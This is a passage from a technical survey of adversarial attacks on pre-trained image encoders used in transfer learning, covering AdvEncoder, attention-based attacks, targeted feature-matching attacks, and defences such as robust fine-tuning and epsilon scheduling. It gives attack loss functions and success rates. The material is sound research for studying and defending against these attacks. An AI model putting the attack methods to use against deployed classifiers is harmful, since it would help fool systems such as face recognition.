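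An attack that changes the encoder's features can still fail if the classifier ignores the direction of the change. Suppose an encoder produces two features, f₁ and f₂, and an attack moves them from (3, 1) to (1, 3). A classifier that decides by the sign of f₁ − f₂ changes its answer, because the score goes from 2 to −2. One that decides by the sign of f₁ + f₂ − 3 keeps its answer, because the score stays at 1. A classifier with many classes has many boundaries in different directions, so a large change is more likely to cross one.

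Two groups developed the idea at about the same time. Ban and Dong published *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (PAP) in 2022. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) says that PAP raises the activations of an encoder's early layers and relies heavily on the pre-training data. Early layers are a sensible target because developers who freeze only part of a network freeze those first.

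Zhou and colleagues proposed AdvEncoder, an attack that does not need the pre-training data. It produces one perturbation that the attacker can add to any image. It can also produce a patch, which is visible but covers only a small area and is easier to use on physical objects.

AdvEncoder trains a generator, and the main term in its loss is

log [ exp(S(E(x′), E(x))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(E(x′), E(xⱼ))/τ) ]

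where S is cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over other images xⱼ. Lowering this makes the altered image less similar to its own original and more similar to other images. A second term increases the change in the image's high-frequency components, meaning its fine texture, because classifiers depend heavily on texture. A third keeps the perturbation small.

Zhou and colleagues wanted a large change in features because small changes did not survive fine-tuning. They plotted the features of adversarial examples from an older method and found that many had left their original class inside the encoder, but the downstream model classified them correctly again after fine-tuning moved the boundaries. AdvEncoder instead pushes the altered images into a separate cluster far from all the normal ones. This further supports the idea that the failure in 2018 came from changing the features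 too little.

The success rate depends on both the encoder and the task. The attacker made the perturbation with CIFAR-10 images. Against an encoder pre-trained with the Barlow Twins method, it succeeded 85.51% of the time when the downstream task was CIFAR-10, 45.67% on STL10 (another set of small photographs) and 87.49% on traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 figure makes the attack look stronger than it is, because the attacker had images from the downstream dataset. On STL10, success ranged from 30.11% to 71.88% across 14 ways of pre-training the encoder.

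### Attention, neurons and other tasks

Later attacks keep the same basic aim but change other quantities inside the encoder. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. For each patch, the transformer computes attention weights that determine how much information that patch takes from every other patch. The attack lowers the dot product between the weights for the clean image and those for the altered image.

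If the clean weights for one patch are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), leaving them unchanged gives a sum of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Changing them to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) gives 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.18. The patch now takes most of its information from a part of the image that previously contributed little.

The attack combines this with a second term for the encoder's output features. The paper's text describes pushing the clean and altered features apart, and the results agree with that. The printed formula would bring them closer together, so it presumably has a sign error.

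Silva and colleagues applied the attack to several tasks without labels or text. At ε = 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to 0% on 1,000 ImageNet images. On a model that outlines objects in a scene, it reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.420 to 0.008, slightly lower than the 0.010 achieved by an attack designed for that task. It was less effective on a model that estimates distances, where it raised the average error from 0.49 to 1.46, compared with 2.60 for a specialised attack.

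Whether it is better to target features or attention depends on the task. With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, changing the features alone fooled a ViT-B/16 classifier on 97.9% of images, compared with 86.4% for changing attention alone. Attention was the better target for tasks that produce captions, distances or outlines, where it matters which part of the image the information comes from.

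Silva and colleagues focused on models that use a public encoder with a small task-specific head or no further training. This makes the attack easy because the attacker has an exact copy of the encoder. When they made adversarial examples on one version of CLIP and tested them on three other image-and-text models, the success rate for the top search result was only 2% to 11%, so an attacker who picks the wrong encoder may achieve very little.

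Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, studied models that classify aerial and satellite images. Developers in this field often start from ImageNet models because labelled images are scarce. The attack picks a neuron φ in the public model and searches for one perturbation δ that minimises the average of

(t − φ(x + δ))²

over a set of public images, where t is a high value chosen by the attacker. This moves the features away from their clean values in one particular direction.

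The remote-sensing attack only needs to cause a wrong label. This is easier than the goal of Rezaei and Liu, who also raised single features but needed the model to accept an input with at least 99% confidence.

A stronger version raises the values of a group of neurons at once, chosen because those values carry a lot of information about one another. Bai and colleagues report that it lowered the accuracy of victim models by 48% on UCM and 60% on AID, two collections of aerial photographs. The attacker used no aerial images and did not know how the developers had adapted the models. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned language models also inherit weaknesses from their public source models.

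### Choosing the label without knowing the task

Moving features away from their clean values gives the attacker no control over the new label. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, replace this objective with one that moves the features towards those of a chosen picture, the threat image x_t. They train a generator to minimise

2 · ‖E(x′) − E(x_t)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂

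The first term matches the features and the second keeps the change small. An attacker who uses a photograph of a sheep as the threat image does not need to know the victim's classes. If the features match closely enough, the victim gives every altered image whatever label it would give the sheep photograph.

Lei and colleagues present their attack as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but Wang and colleagues had already matched features in this way in 2018. The main difference is that the 2018 method optimised each pair of images separately, while Lei and colleagues train a generator that alters each new image in a single pass. The attacker would presumably have to train another generator for each new threat image.

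Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods. The table gives the share of altered images that received the threat image's label, averaged over the encoders. Animals10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal.

| Images used to train the generator | Downstream task: CIFAR-10 | Downstream task: STL10 | Downstream task: Animals10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
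| STL10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| Animals10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

These rates are slightly inflated because they include images that already belonged to the target class, about one in ten on CIFAR-10. A more serious problem is that the paper gives no number for the perturbation budget, so the rates can't be compared fairly with those of Zhang and colleagues at 8/255. The examples shown look similar to the originals, but the researchers say the changes became noticeable when they increased the weight on the first term from 2 to 5.

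The lowest average, 60.83%, combines very different rates across encoders. The rate was 98.25% for an encoder pre-trained with labels using the SupCon method and 21.20% for one pre-trained using MoCo v3. The choice of threat image mattered less. With nine other threat images, the average rate over the three tasks ranged from 83.69% for a butterfly to 100% for a sheep.

A targeted attack seems to need a separate perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues tried to find a single perturbation for all images, as AdvEncoder does, the average success rate over seven encoders on Animals10 dropped from 99.97% to 9.13%, about the rate expected if the perturbation had no effect. This makes sense because different images start from different features and need different changes to reach the same point.

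The attack also worked on encoders other than the one the attacker had used. Lei and colleagues trained generators on one of four encoders and tested them on eight others. The average success rate was between 56% and 81%, although individual rates went as low as 3.61%. This is far better transfer than Silva and colleagues found between image-and-text models. But all of the encoders in Lei and colleagues' test had the same ResNet-18 architecture and pre-training data, so the attacker's encoder differed from the target only in its pre-training method.

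Lei and colleagues also let the developer fine-tune the encoder together with the new classification layer. For five of the six encoders tested, the attack still produced the chosen label more than 99% of the time on average, and for the sixth it did so 84.26% of the time. They explain that fine-tuning barely changes an encoder that is already well trained. This is plausible here because the downstream dataset, STL10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, the pre-training dataset. Adapting an encoder to X-rays or traffic signs would probably require changing it much more, which might weaken the attack.

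## Starting from a robust pre-trained model and keeping its robustness

The attacks in the previous section work because a small change to an image's pixels can move a public encoder's features a long way. If the publisher had adversarially trained the encoder, a change of the same size might move its features only a little. An attacker would still have an exact copy of the encoder, but it would be much less useful to them. A developer who starts from such a robust source model could end up with a fine-tuned model that is both accurate and robust. The main difficulty is that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy the source model's robustness.

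### Why a classifier can inherit robustness

Suppose a developer freezes an encoder and trains a new last layer on its features. Let g(x) be the feature vector of an image x, and W_y the last layer's weights for class y. The score for class y is W_y · g(x), so the gap between the scores of class y and another class j is (W_y − W_j) · g(x).

An attacker who moves the features by a vector v changes that gap by (W_y − W_j) · v. The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. If no perturbation within the budget can move the features by more than r, then

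change in the gap ≤ ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · r

Suppose class y leads class j by 2.0, the norm of the weight difference is 4 and r = 0.4. The lead can shrink by at most 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so y still leads by at least 0.4. Class y stays ahead for any r below 0.5. At r = 0.6 the lead could shrink by 2.4 and j could win, but only if the attacker can move the features in nearly the opposite direction to W_y − W_j.

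Like any guarantee against white-box attacks, the bound also covers feature matching, the backbone attack and every other transfer-learning attack within the same budget.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this for any number of classes. The predicted label y cannot change if, for every perturbation δ within the budget,

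‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ the smallest value, over all j ≠ y, of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

where f_y and f_j are the scores on the clean image. The last layer must be linear and must act directly on the encoder's features, but it does not matter how anyone trained the encoder. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label stays wrong.

A second theorem bounds the average damage. Nern and colleagues define the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score as the furthest that a perturbation within the budget can move an image's features, averaged over n images. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

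adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ L(W) · C₁ · AS + C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

where L(W) measures the size of the last layer's weights. The theorem has three further conditions:

- the loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the scores
- the loss never exceeds C₂
- the n images are independent random draws from the data

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets the first condition with C₁ = 2 if L(W) is the length of the longest weight vector. The final term, which accounts for sampling error, is about 0.014 times C₂ with 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05.

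### How much the bound explains

Nern and colleagues tested their theorems on two robust source models from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. They froze each encoder, trained a new last layer on clean images and attacked the resulting model with 20 steps of PGD. The downstream tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenery and buildings). The last column below shows the share of images that met the condition of the first theorem.

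| Source data and attack budget | Downstream task | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
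| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, as expected, but the condition is stricter than necessary. With the CIFAR-100 model and CIFAR-10 as the downstream task, only about a third of the robust images met it. The second theorem is even looser. In the same test, its upper bound on the rise in loss was 4.4 × 2 × 0.98, or about 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74.

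These percentages are also not certificates. Computing r exactly is impractical for a large network, so Nern and colleagues searched for the largest movement of the features with PGD, which can miss it.

The AS score may be more useful to a developer than the theorems, because it needs no labels and no trained classifier. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet's own images, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images. Robust accuracy collapsed on exactly those last two tasks. An encoder can be robust on images like those its publisher used and fragile on others, and a developer can check this before fine-tuning. The search behind the score also closely resembles the backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues, since both push features away from their clean values, so a low score suggests that the attack would have little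 effect.

Given the second theorem, keeping the last layer's weights small also seems like an easy improvement, but it can make the loss react less to an attack without making the classifier harder to fool. Halving every weight, for example, halves both the gaps between scores and the norms of the weight differences, so no label changes, yet the loss usually reacts less. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights on CIFAR-10, L(W) fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46, but these results do not prove that the classifier became harder to fool.

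### Frozen robust features

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues took a robust ImageNet model and continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports that this produced more robustness than adversarial training on those datasets from scratch. But the approach still requires adversarial training on the downstream data.

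Shafahi and colleagues investigated which parts of a network make it robust. They divided adversarially trained CIFAR networks into 17 blocks, reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on clean images. Then they did the same with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on. Robust accuracy held up when they retrained only the end of the network, but dropped suddenly once they retrained more of it. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the features that the last layer takes as input.

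If a pre-trained network's robustness lies in the layers before the last one, a classifier that keeps those layers and trains a new last layer on clean images should inherit it. Researchers tested this by freezing those layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and attacking the resulting classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 5/255.

| Downstream task | Source model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
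|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Using the robust source model lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points and raised robust accuracy from near zero. Adversarial training on the downstream data reached much higher robust accuracy, 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100, but lower clean accuracy. The frozen features gave roughly half that robust accuracy without using any adversarial examples from the new task.

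These results are hard to reconcile with those of Nern and colleagues, whose robust ImageNet encoder kept only 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a perturbation budget five times smaller. The two studies used different source models and may also have applied the perturbation at different stages. Shafahi and colleagues treat enlarging the images as part of the network in some of their models. An attacker who has to alter a 32 × 32 image before it is enlarged controls 3,072 values, compared with 196,608 for a 256 × 256 image. The same ε therefore describes very different attacks in the two cases, so anyone comparing robust accuracies across papers needs to check where the perturbation was applied.

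Frozen features look best on small datasets. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared three methods: adversarial training from scratch, adversarial fine-tuning of the robust ImageNet model, and training a new last layer on its frozen features. With very few images per class, the frozen features gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy than the frozen features. The downstream tasks that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2022 are near the small end of that range.

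One of their side experiments illustrates the risk of gradient masking. They replaced the single new layer with several, on top of an ordinary ImageNet encoder with no robustness. With five hidden layers, robust accuracy under PGD appeared to rise from 0% to 6.61%. They suspected that the extra layers had made the classifier so confident that PGD's gradients vanished. When they switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the scores before softmax, accuracy fell back to 0.00%. Classifiers built on the robust encoder kept their robustness under the same test.

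### Keeping the features close during full fine-tuning

Freezing the encoder limits clean accuracy, so developers often want to train every layer. Doing this with ordinary training can remove nearly all of the source model's robustness. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of their robust CIFAR-100 model for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. The AS score rose from 0.98 to 8.93, so the features themselves had become fragile.

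Shafahi and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2019, borrowed from research on how to teach a network a new task without its forgetting the old one. They add a penalty to the loss:

loss = L(x, y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖₂

where g₀ is the robust source encoder and g the encoder in training. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run every training image through the source encoder once and store the features.
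2. Train only the new last layer for the first half of the iterations, so that a random layer does not disturb the encoder.
3. Train all the weights with the penalty, at a lower learning rate, but leave the batch normalisation layers as they were.

The whole process uses clean images, and the penalty takes little computation because the features are stored. But the developer cannot use the usual random crops and flips during training, because the stored features would no longer match the images.

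The constant λ sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Transferring a robust CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10 gave 89.07% clean and 0.61% robust accuracy with λ = 0.0000001, and 73.39% and 18.62% with λ = 0.1. The best compromise was around λ = 0.005. The table compares this setting with other ways of building a CIFAR-10 classifier, all attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Source model | Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
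|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, every layer | 87.25% | 45.84% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Ordinary | Last layer only | 83.05% | 0.00% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Robust | Last layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Robust | Every layer, with the penalty | 79.35% | 17.61% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Robust | Last layer only | 70.9% | 42.2% | Nern and colleagues |
| Robust | Every layer, no penalty | 94.2% | 3.9% | Nern and colleagues |

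The penalty raised clean accuracy by 7 points over the frozen encoder without reducing robustness. The resulting 79.35% is still far below the 95% that an ordinary network reaches on CIFAR-10.

The two groups' frozen classifiers had nearly the same clean accuracy but very different robust accuracy. Much of the difference in robustness is probably due to the source model, because Nern and colleagues used a later one, trained with better data augmentation. Their attack may also have been weaker, because they chose PGD's step size to move the features as far as possible, which is not necessarily the best setting for fooling the classifier.

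There is also a gap in the reasoning behind the penalty. It keeps g close to g₀ on clean training images, but robustness depends on how g behaves on altered ones. By the triangle inequality, the distance that a perturbation moves the new features is at most the sum of three distances:

‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x + δ)‖ + ‖g₀(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖ + ‖g₀(x) − g(x)‖

The robust source model keeps the second distance small, and the penalty keeps the third small. Nothing in the training controls the first distance. The experiments suggest that it stays small when λ is large enough, but they cover only a few image datasets.

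Freezing is not always the safer choice either. With the robust ImageNet model and a budget of 1/255, Nern and colleagues got better results from training every layer:

| Downstream task | Last layer only: clean / robust | Every layer: clean / robust | Last layer first, then every layer: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
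| Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

The largest gains came on the two tasks with high AS scores, where the frozen features were already fragile. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score may indicate when a developer should train the encoder. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the attack budget here is an eighth of the one in the CIFAR-100 tests, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with a budget of 8/255.

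### Higher accuracy is a different benefit

Starting from a robust model can also improve accuracy on clean images. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned robust and ordinary ImageNet models for 12 image classification tasks, using only clean images. With frozen encoders, the robust models had higher clean accuracy on all 12 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin (81.16% against 60.08% on CIFAR-100). With every layer trained, they were ahead on nine tasks, level on one, and behind by less than 0.2 percentage points on the other two.

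It is surprising that robust models can transfer better, because they are worse at ImageNet itself. One architecture scored 73.66% on ImageNet with ordinary training and 56.78% with adversarial training. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained version scored 97.27% there and the ordinary one 96.08%. Salman and colleagues think adversarial training makes a network learn more general features, closer to the ones people use, though they call the question open.

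The study set out to compare the fine-tuned models' accuracy on clean images, so its results don't show that those models were robust. The 3.9% that Nern and colleagues found shows how little accuracy on clean images implies about robustness. Salman and colleagues also trained source models at several robustness levels and picked the best for each task. The best L2 budgets were 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. A developer who picks the source model that gives the highest accuracy may therefore pick one that was barely robust even before fine-tuning.

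Still, the result removes one common reason to avoid robust source models. A developer who doesn't care about adversarial examples might choose a robust model for its accuracy.

### Adversarial fine-tuning from robust models

When the downstream dataset is large enough, adversarial fine-tuning usually gives more robustness than frozen features. Researchers have proposed several ways to do it without losing what the source model learned. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) discusses three of them.

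TWINS (Liu et al., 2023) deals with batch normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average and divide by its typical spread. Both numbers depend on the data. Suppose a feature has an average of 2 and a spread of 1 on the source data, but 5 and 2 on the downstream data. A value of 6 becomes 4 under the source statistics and 0.5 under the downstream ones, so later layers receive inputs quite different from those they learned to handle. TWINS runs two networks that share all their weights. One uses the source model's statistics and the other uses those of the downstream data. The shared weights have to work with both, which presumably helps keep them close to the robust pre-trained weights.

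AutoLoRa (Xu et al., 2024) addresses the problem that accuracy on clean images and accuracy on adversarial images can require different changes to the same weights. It adds a LoRA branch alongside the existing weights and trains that branch on the clean images, while the robust encoder learns from the adversarial ones. AutoLoRa relies on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the clean loss when a perturbation changes the network's predicted probabilities. Ngnawé et al. say that TRADES is harder to scale than standard adversarial training.

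The third method, RoLi, is the simplest. Hua and colleagues (2024) freeze the robust encoder and train the new last layer on adversarial examples. They then unfreeze the encoder and continue adversarial training on the whole network. If the encoder were trained from the start, the random last layer would produce gradients that have little to do with the task, and these would alter the robust features. Shafahi and colleagues trained the last layer first for much the same reason, but on clean images.

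All three methods depend on a robust source model. Liu and colleagues call robust pre-training "indispensable to downstream robustness", AutoLoRa did worst with an ordinary source model, and the first step of RoLi failed badly on an ordinary encoder. RoLi's failure makes sense because a linear layer can do little if a small perturbation can move the frozen features beneath it almost anywhere.

### Starting from an ordinary public model

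Few developers have a suitable source model for this approach. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, nearly all the widely used pre-trained models in public repositories are non-robust, because adversarial pre-training takes a lot of compute and publishers care more about general-purpose features. They therefore studied what happens when a developer adversarially fine-tunes a non-robust model.

Adversarial fine-tuning often sharply reduces accuracy on clean images. One study fine-tuned two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on five datasets with various perturbation budgets. Even a budget of 1/255 reduced clean accuracy by up to 14%, and a budget of 4/255 reduced it by at least 10%. In the worst cases, the fine-tuned model classified fewer than 5% of clean images correctly.

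The cause seems to be a delay before accuracy starts to rise. In ordinary fine-tuning, it rises from the first epoch (one pass through the data). In adversarial fine-tuning with a perturbation size of 4/255, the rise took about 10 epochs to begin on Caltech-256, 25 on a dataset of car models and more than 30 on one of aircraft models. Longer delays were associated with worse final models, with a correlation above 90%. The network has to learn an unfamiliar task from images altered to mislead it, while it still has the fragile features it started with.

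Ngnawé and colleagues' solution is to begin with an easier problem. Their method, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes the training budget over time:

- in the early epochs, ε = 0, so this is ordinary fine-tuning
- in the middle, ε rises in a straight line
- in the final epochs, ε stays at the target

For instance, if the rise ran from epoch 10 to epoch 40 with a target of 8/255, the network would train at 4/255 in epoch 25. The table shows the results for Swin with a target of 4/255.

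| Dataset | Fixed ε: clean | Fixed ε: robust | Scheduled ε: clean | Scheduled ε: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.70% | 4.80% | 73.80% | 32.00% |
| Caltech-256 | 79.97% | 57.16% | 85.43% | 56.39% |
| Cars | 60.20% | 29.70% | 84.70% | 43.20% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 72.25% | 41.87% | 82.29% | 41.61% |
| Stanford Dogs | 61.89% | 26.89% | 72.70% | 24.32% |

Across six source models and five datasets, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 cases. Most of the gains in robustness came from models that had failed to learn under the fixed budget but learned with the schedule. Where the fixed budget already worked, robust accuracy often stayed about the same or fell slightly, and it fell in nine of the 30 cases. The improvements in models that had failed to learn were larger at 8/255. On the car dataset, Swin went from 13.20% clean and 5.60% robust accuracy to 78.00% and 23.50%.

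The paper's preferred measure, expected robustness, makes the schedule look better than robust accuracy alone does. It averages a model's accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. If accuracy falls steadily from 70% on clean images to 20% at the target, expected robustness is 45%. This is a fair summary for choosing between models for general use, but accuracy at the full budget matters more for security, because an attacker with a budget of 4/255 has no reason to use less.

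These results weaken the claim that robust pre-training is necessary, because a developer can evidently get useful robustness without it. But they compare two ways of training from the same ordinary model, so they don't show how much a robust one would have added. Developers who cannot influence pre-training could also harden a released encoder once and reuse it for many tasks, which is the aim of *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026).

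### What it costs

Training a new last layer on frozen robust features takes no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning of that layer, since the publisher has already done the adversarial training. The feature penalty adds one pass of the training images through the source model. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that adversarial fine-tuning takes about k times as much computation as their frozen-feature method when PGD takes k steps, and they used three steps.

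*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tests adversarial fine-tuning with single-step FGSM in place of PGD. Training took a quarter of the time, and the FGSM models lost on average only 0.39% of robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 1.39% at 8/255. FGSM is risky for training from scratch, as Mądry and colleagues found, but it appears to be more stable in fine-tuning, especially when the developer trains few parameters. When only the last layer was trained, FGSM remained stable up to 32/255.

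The computation required is therefore a weaker reason for leaving a fine-tuned model undefended than it was in 2022. Lost accuracy is harder to avoid. Of the methods above, only those that start from a suitable robust model and keep most of its features avoid adversarial training on the downstream data, and they lose clean accuracy whenever the new images differ much from the pre-training images.

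### Robust models as tools for attackers

Publishing more robust models would make these methods easier to use, but *Defense That Attacks* found that robust models also make better surrogates for attackers. Its transfer tests used eight small ImageNet networks as surrogates and 16 larger ones as targets, with half of each group adversarially trained. The attack followed gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one, and was tested on 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

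| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates produced better attacks on both robust and ordinary targets, and the difference was very large when the target was robust. The researchers think this is because adversarially trained networks learn to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. For a picture of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. The explanation is plausible, though it is based on a handful of such pictures.

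The 13.16% comes from attacks at 16/255, eight times the 2/255 that these networks were trained to withstand. White-box PGD had already reduced their accuracy to between 3% and 13% at 5/255. Their clean accuracy was only 50% to 72%, so ordinary surrogates, which left them at 48.09%, did fairly little harm. The effect is milder within a network's training budget. Examples from another robust copy fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues less often than a direct attack did.

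The targets were also all ImageNet classifiers, and none was fine-tuned from a surrogate. A model fine-tuned from a public robust encoder shares the encoder's weights as well as its general kind of features, so adversarial examples made on the encoder would probably transfer even better. The feature penalty could increase transfer further because it is meant to keep the new features close to the public ones. Neither Shafahi and colleagues nor Nern and colleagues report attacks that start from the source model. Their white-box figures should in principle cover such attacks, but only if PGD found the worst perturbations.

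Developers who adversarially fine-tune an ordinary public model may have an advantage that Ngnawé and colleagues do not mention. The attacker can download the source model and use it as a surrogate, but the table shows that attacks transfer least well from an ordinary surrogate to a robust target. This is worth testing directly by fine-tuning a robust and an ordinary source model for the same task and attacking each result from its own source. The advantage would be limited in any case, because the attacker could use another robust model as the surrogate.

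That is also the main reason not to withhold robust models. RobustBench already distributes them, and those from the 2025 study are public too. Attackers can therefore already get a robust surrogate, but developers who need a robust source model for a particular architecture or type of image often can't find one. Withholding new models would mostly hurt those developers. The extra harm to people who run ordinary models also seems modest, since robust surrogates lowered those targets' accuracy from 32.88% to 26.58%.

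Publishers should state the norm and budget they trained for, because a developer could otherwise wrongly assume that a model trained for 2/255 is robust at 16/255. *Defense That Attacks* recommends measuring how well a model's adversarial examples transfer to other models, as well as how well the model itself resists attacks. Developers can make adversarial examples on the robust source model and test them on the fine-tuned one, both at the stated budget and somewhat above it.

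## Making the fine-tuned model differ from its source

Keeping the fine-tuned model's features close to the source model's makes sense when the source is robust, but most public models are not. Transfer-learning attacks work because the fine-tuned model responds to altered images much as its source does, so a developer who starts from a non-robust model may want to make the two respond differently. This is a narrower goal than adversarial training, because a model that differs greatly from its source can still be easy to fool for an attacker who has the fine-tuned weights.

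### The neuron-distance defence

Wang and colleagues proposed such a defence in 2018, in the paper that introduced their feature-matching attack. The developer starts with a finished model whose first K layers are frozen copies, unfreezes every layer and retrains on the same data with a new objective:

minimise: the classification loss

subject to: Σ over training images x of ‖ |W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖₂ > D

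T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the features that layer K produces in the source model and the fine-tuned model, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For each feature, |W| contains the sum of the absolute weights that carry it into the next layer, so a change counts for more if the next layer relies more on that feature. Suppose two features have weights of 2 and 0.5, and retraining changes an image's features from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The weighted differences are 4 and 1, and the distance is √17, or about 4.1.

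The developer chooses the threshold D. A higher value pushes the models further apart but eventually lowers accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggest raising it gradually for as long as accuracy remains acceptable. They tested the retrained models with the same attack as before:

| Task | | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Clean accuracy | 98.55% | 95.69% |
| Faces | Targeted success | 92.6% | 30.87% |
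| Faces | Untargeted success | 100% | 91.45% |
| Irises | Clean accuracy | 88.27% | 91.0% |
| Irises | Targeted success | 100% | 12.6% |
| Irises | Untargeted success | 100% | 94.83% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the original targeted rate for irises as 95.9%.) The defence makes it much harder to impersonate a particular person, but someone who only wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for anyone else still succeeds more than nine times out of ten. An untargeted attack only has to move the features out of the region where they started, rather than into one particular region as a targeted attack must, so a rough idea of the victim's features is often enough.

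Retraining the face model took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. The retraining is needed only once, and Wang and colleagues consider the time reasonable for the extra security.

The paper's test for identifying the source model also failed on the retrained models. Images crafted on the correct source gave a Gini coefficient above 0.98, when a match should give less than 0.1. However, the test had already failed on undefended models with some retrained layers. The label-only test that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 would be harder to evade. They also point out that such tests can help trace a model's origin in an intellectual property dispute, so a defence that hides the source from attackers may also hide it from the source model's owner.

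### Possible countermeasures

Wang and colleagues claim that their scheme "has no clear countermeasures" because attackers lack the downstream training data and so cannot reproduce the retrained model. They did not test this claim with an adaptive attack.

The argument rules out an exact replica, but an attacker only needs a surrogate with similar weaknesses. Someone attacking the face model could collect other photographs of faces, apply the same defence to several copies of the source model, and craft an image that fools all of them. An attacker who can send a few hundred queries could instead start from an example made on the source model and use the victim model's scores to improve it, as in the 2022 attack by Zhang and Song's group. Either attack might fail, but both can be tried without the private training data. An untargeted attacker, who only wants the model to give a wrong answer,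 has little need for any countermeasure.

A model can also satisfy the constraint without becoming harder to attack, because the distance between the two models' features does not measure whether they react in the same way when the image changes. Suppose a classifier's score is f₁ − f₂, and retraining adds 10 to both features of every image. With weights of 1, each image's features are now 14.1 away from the source model's, which could satisfy a demanding threshold. But every score is unchanged, so every adversarial example works as well as before. The fall in targeted success shows that retraining did more than this in practice.

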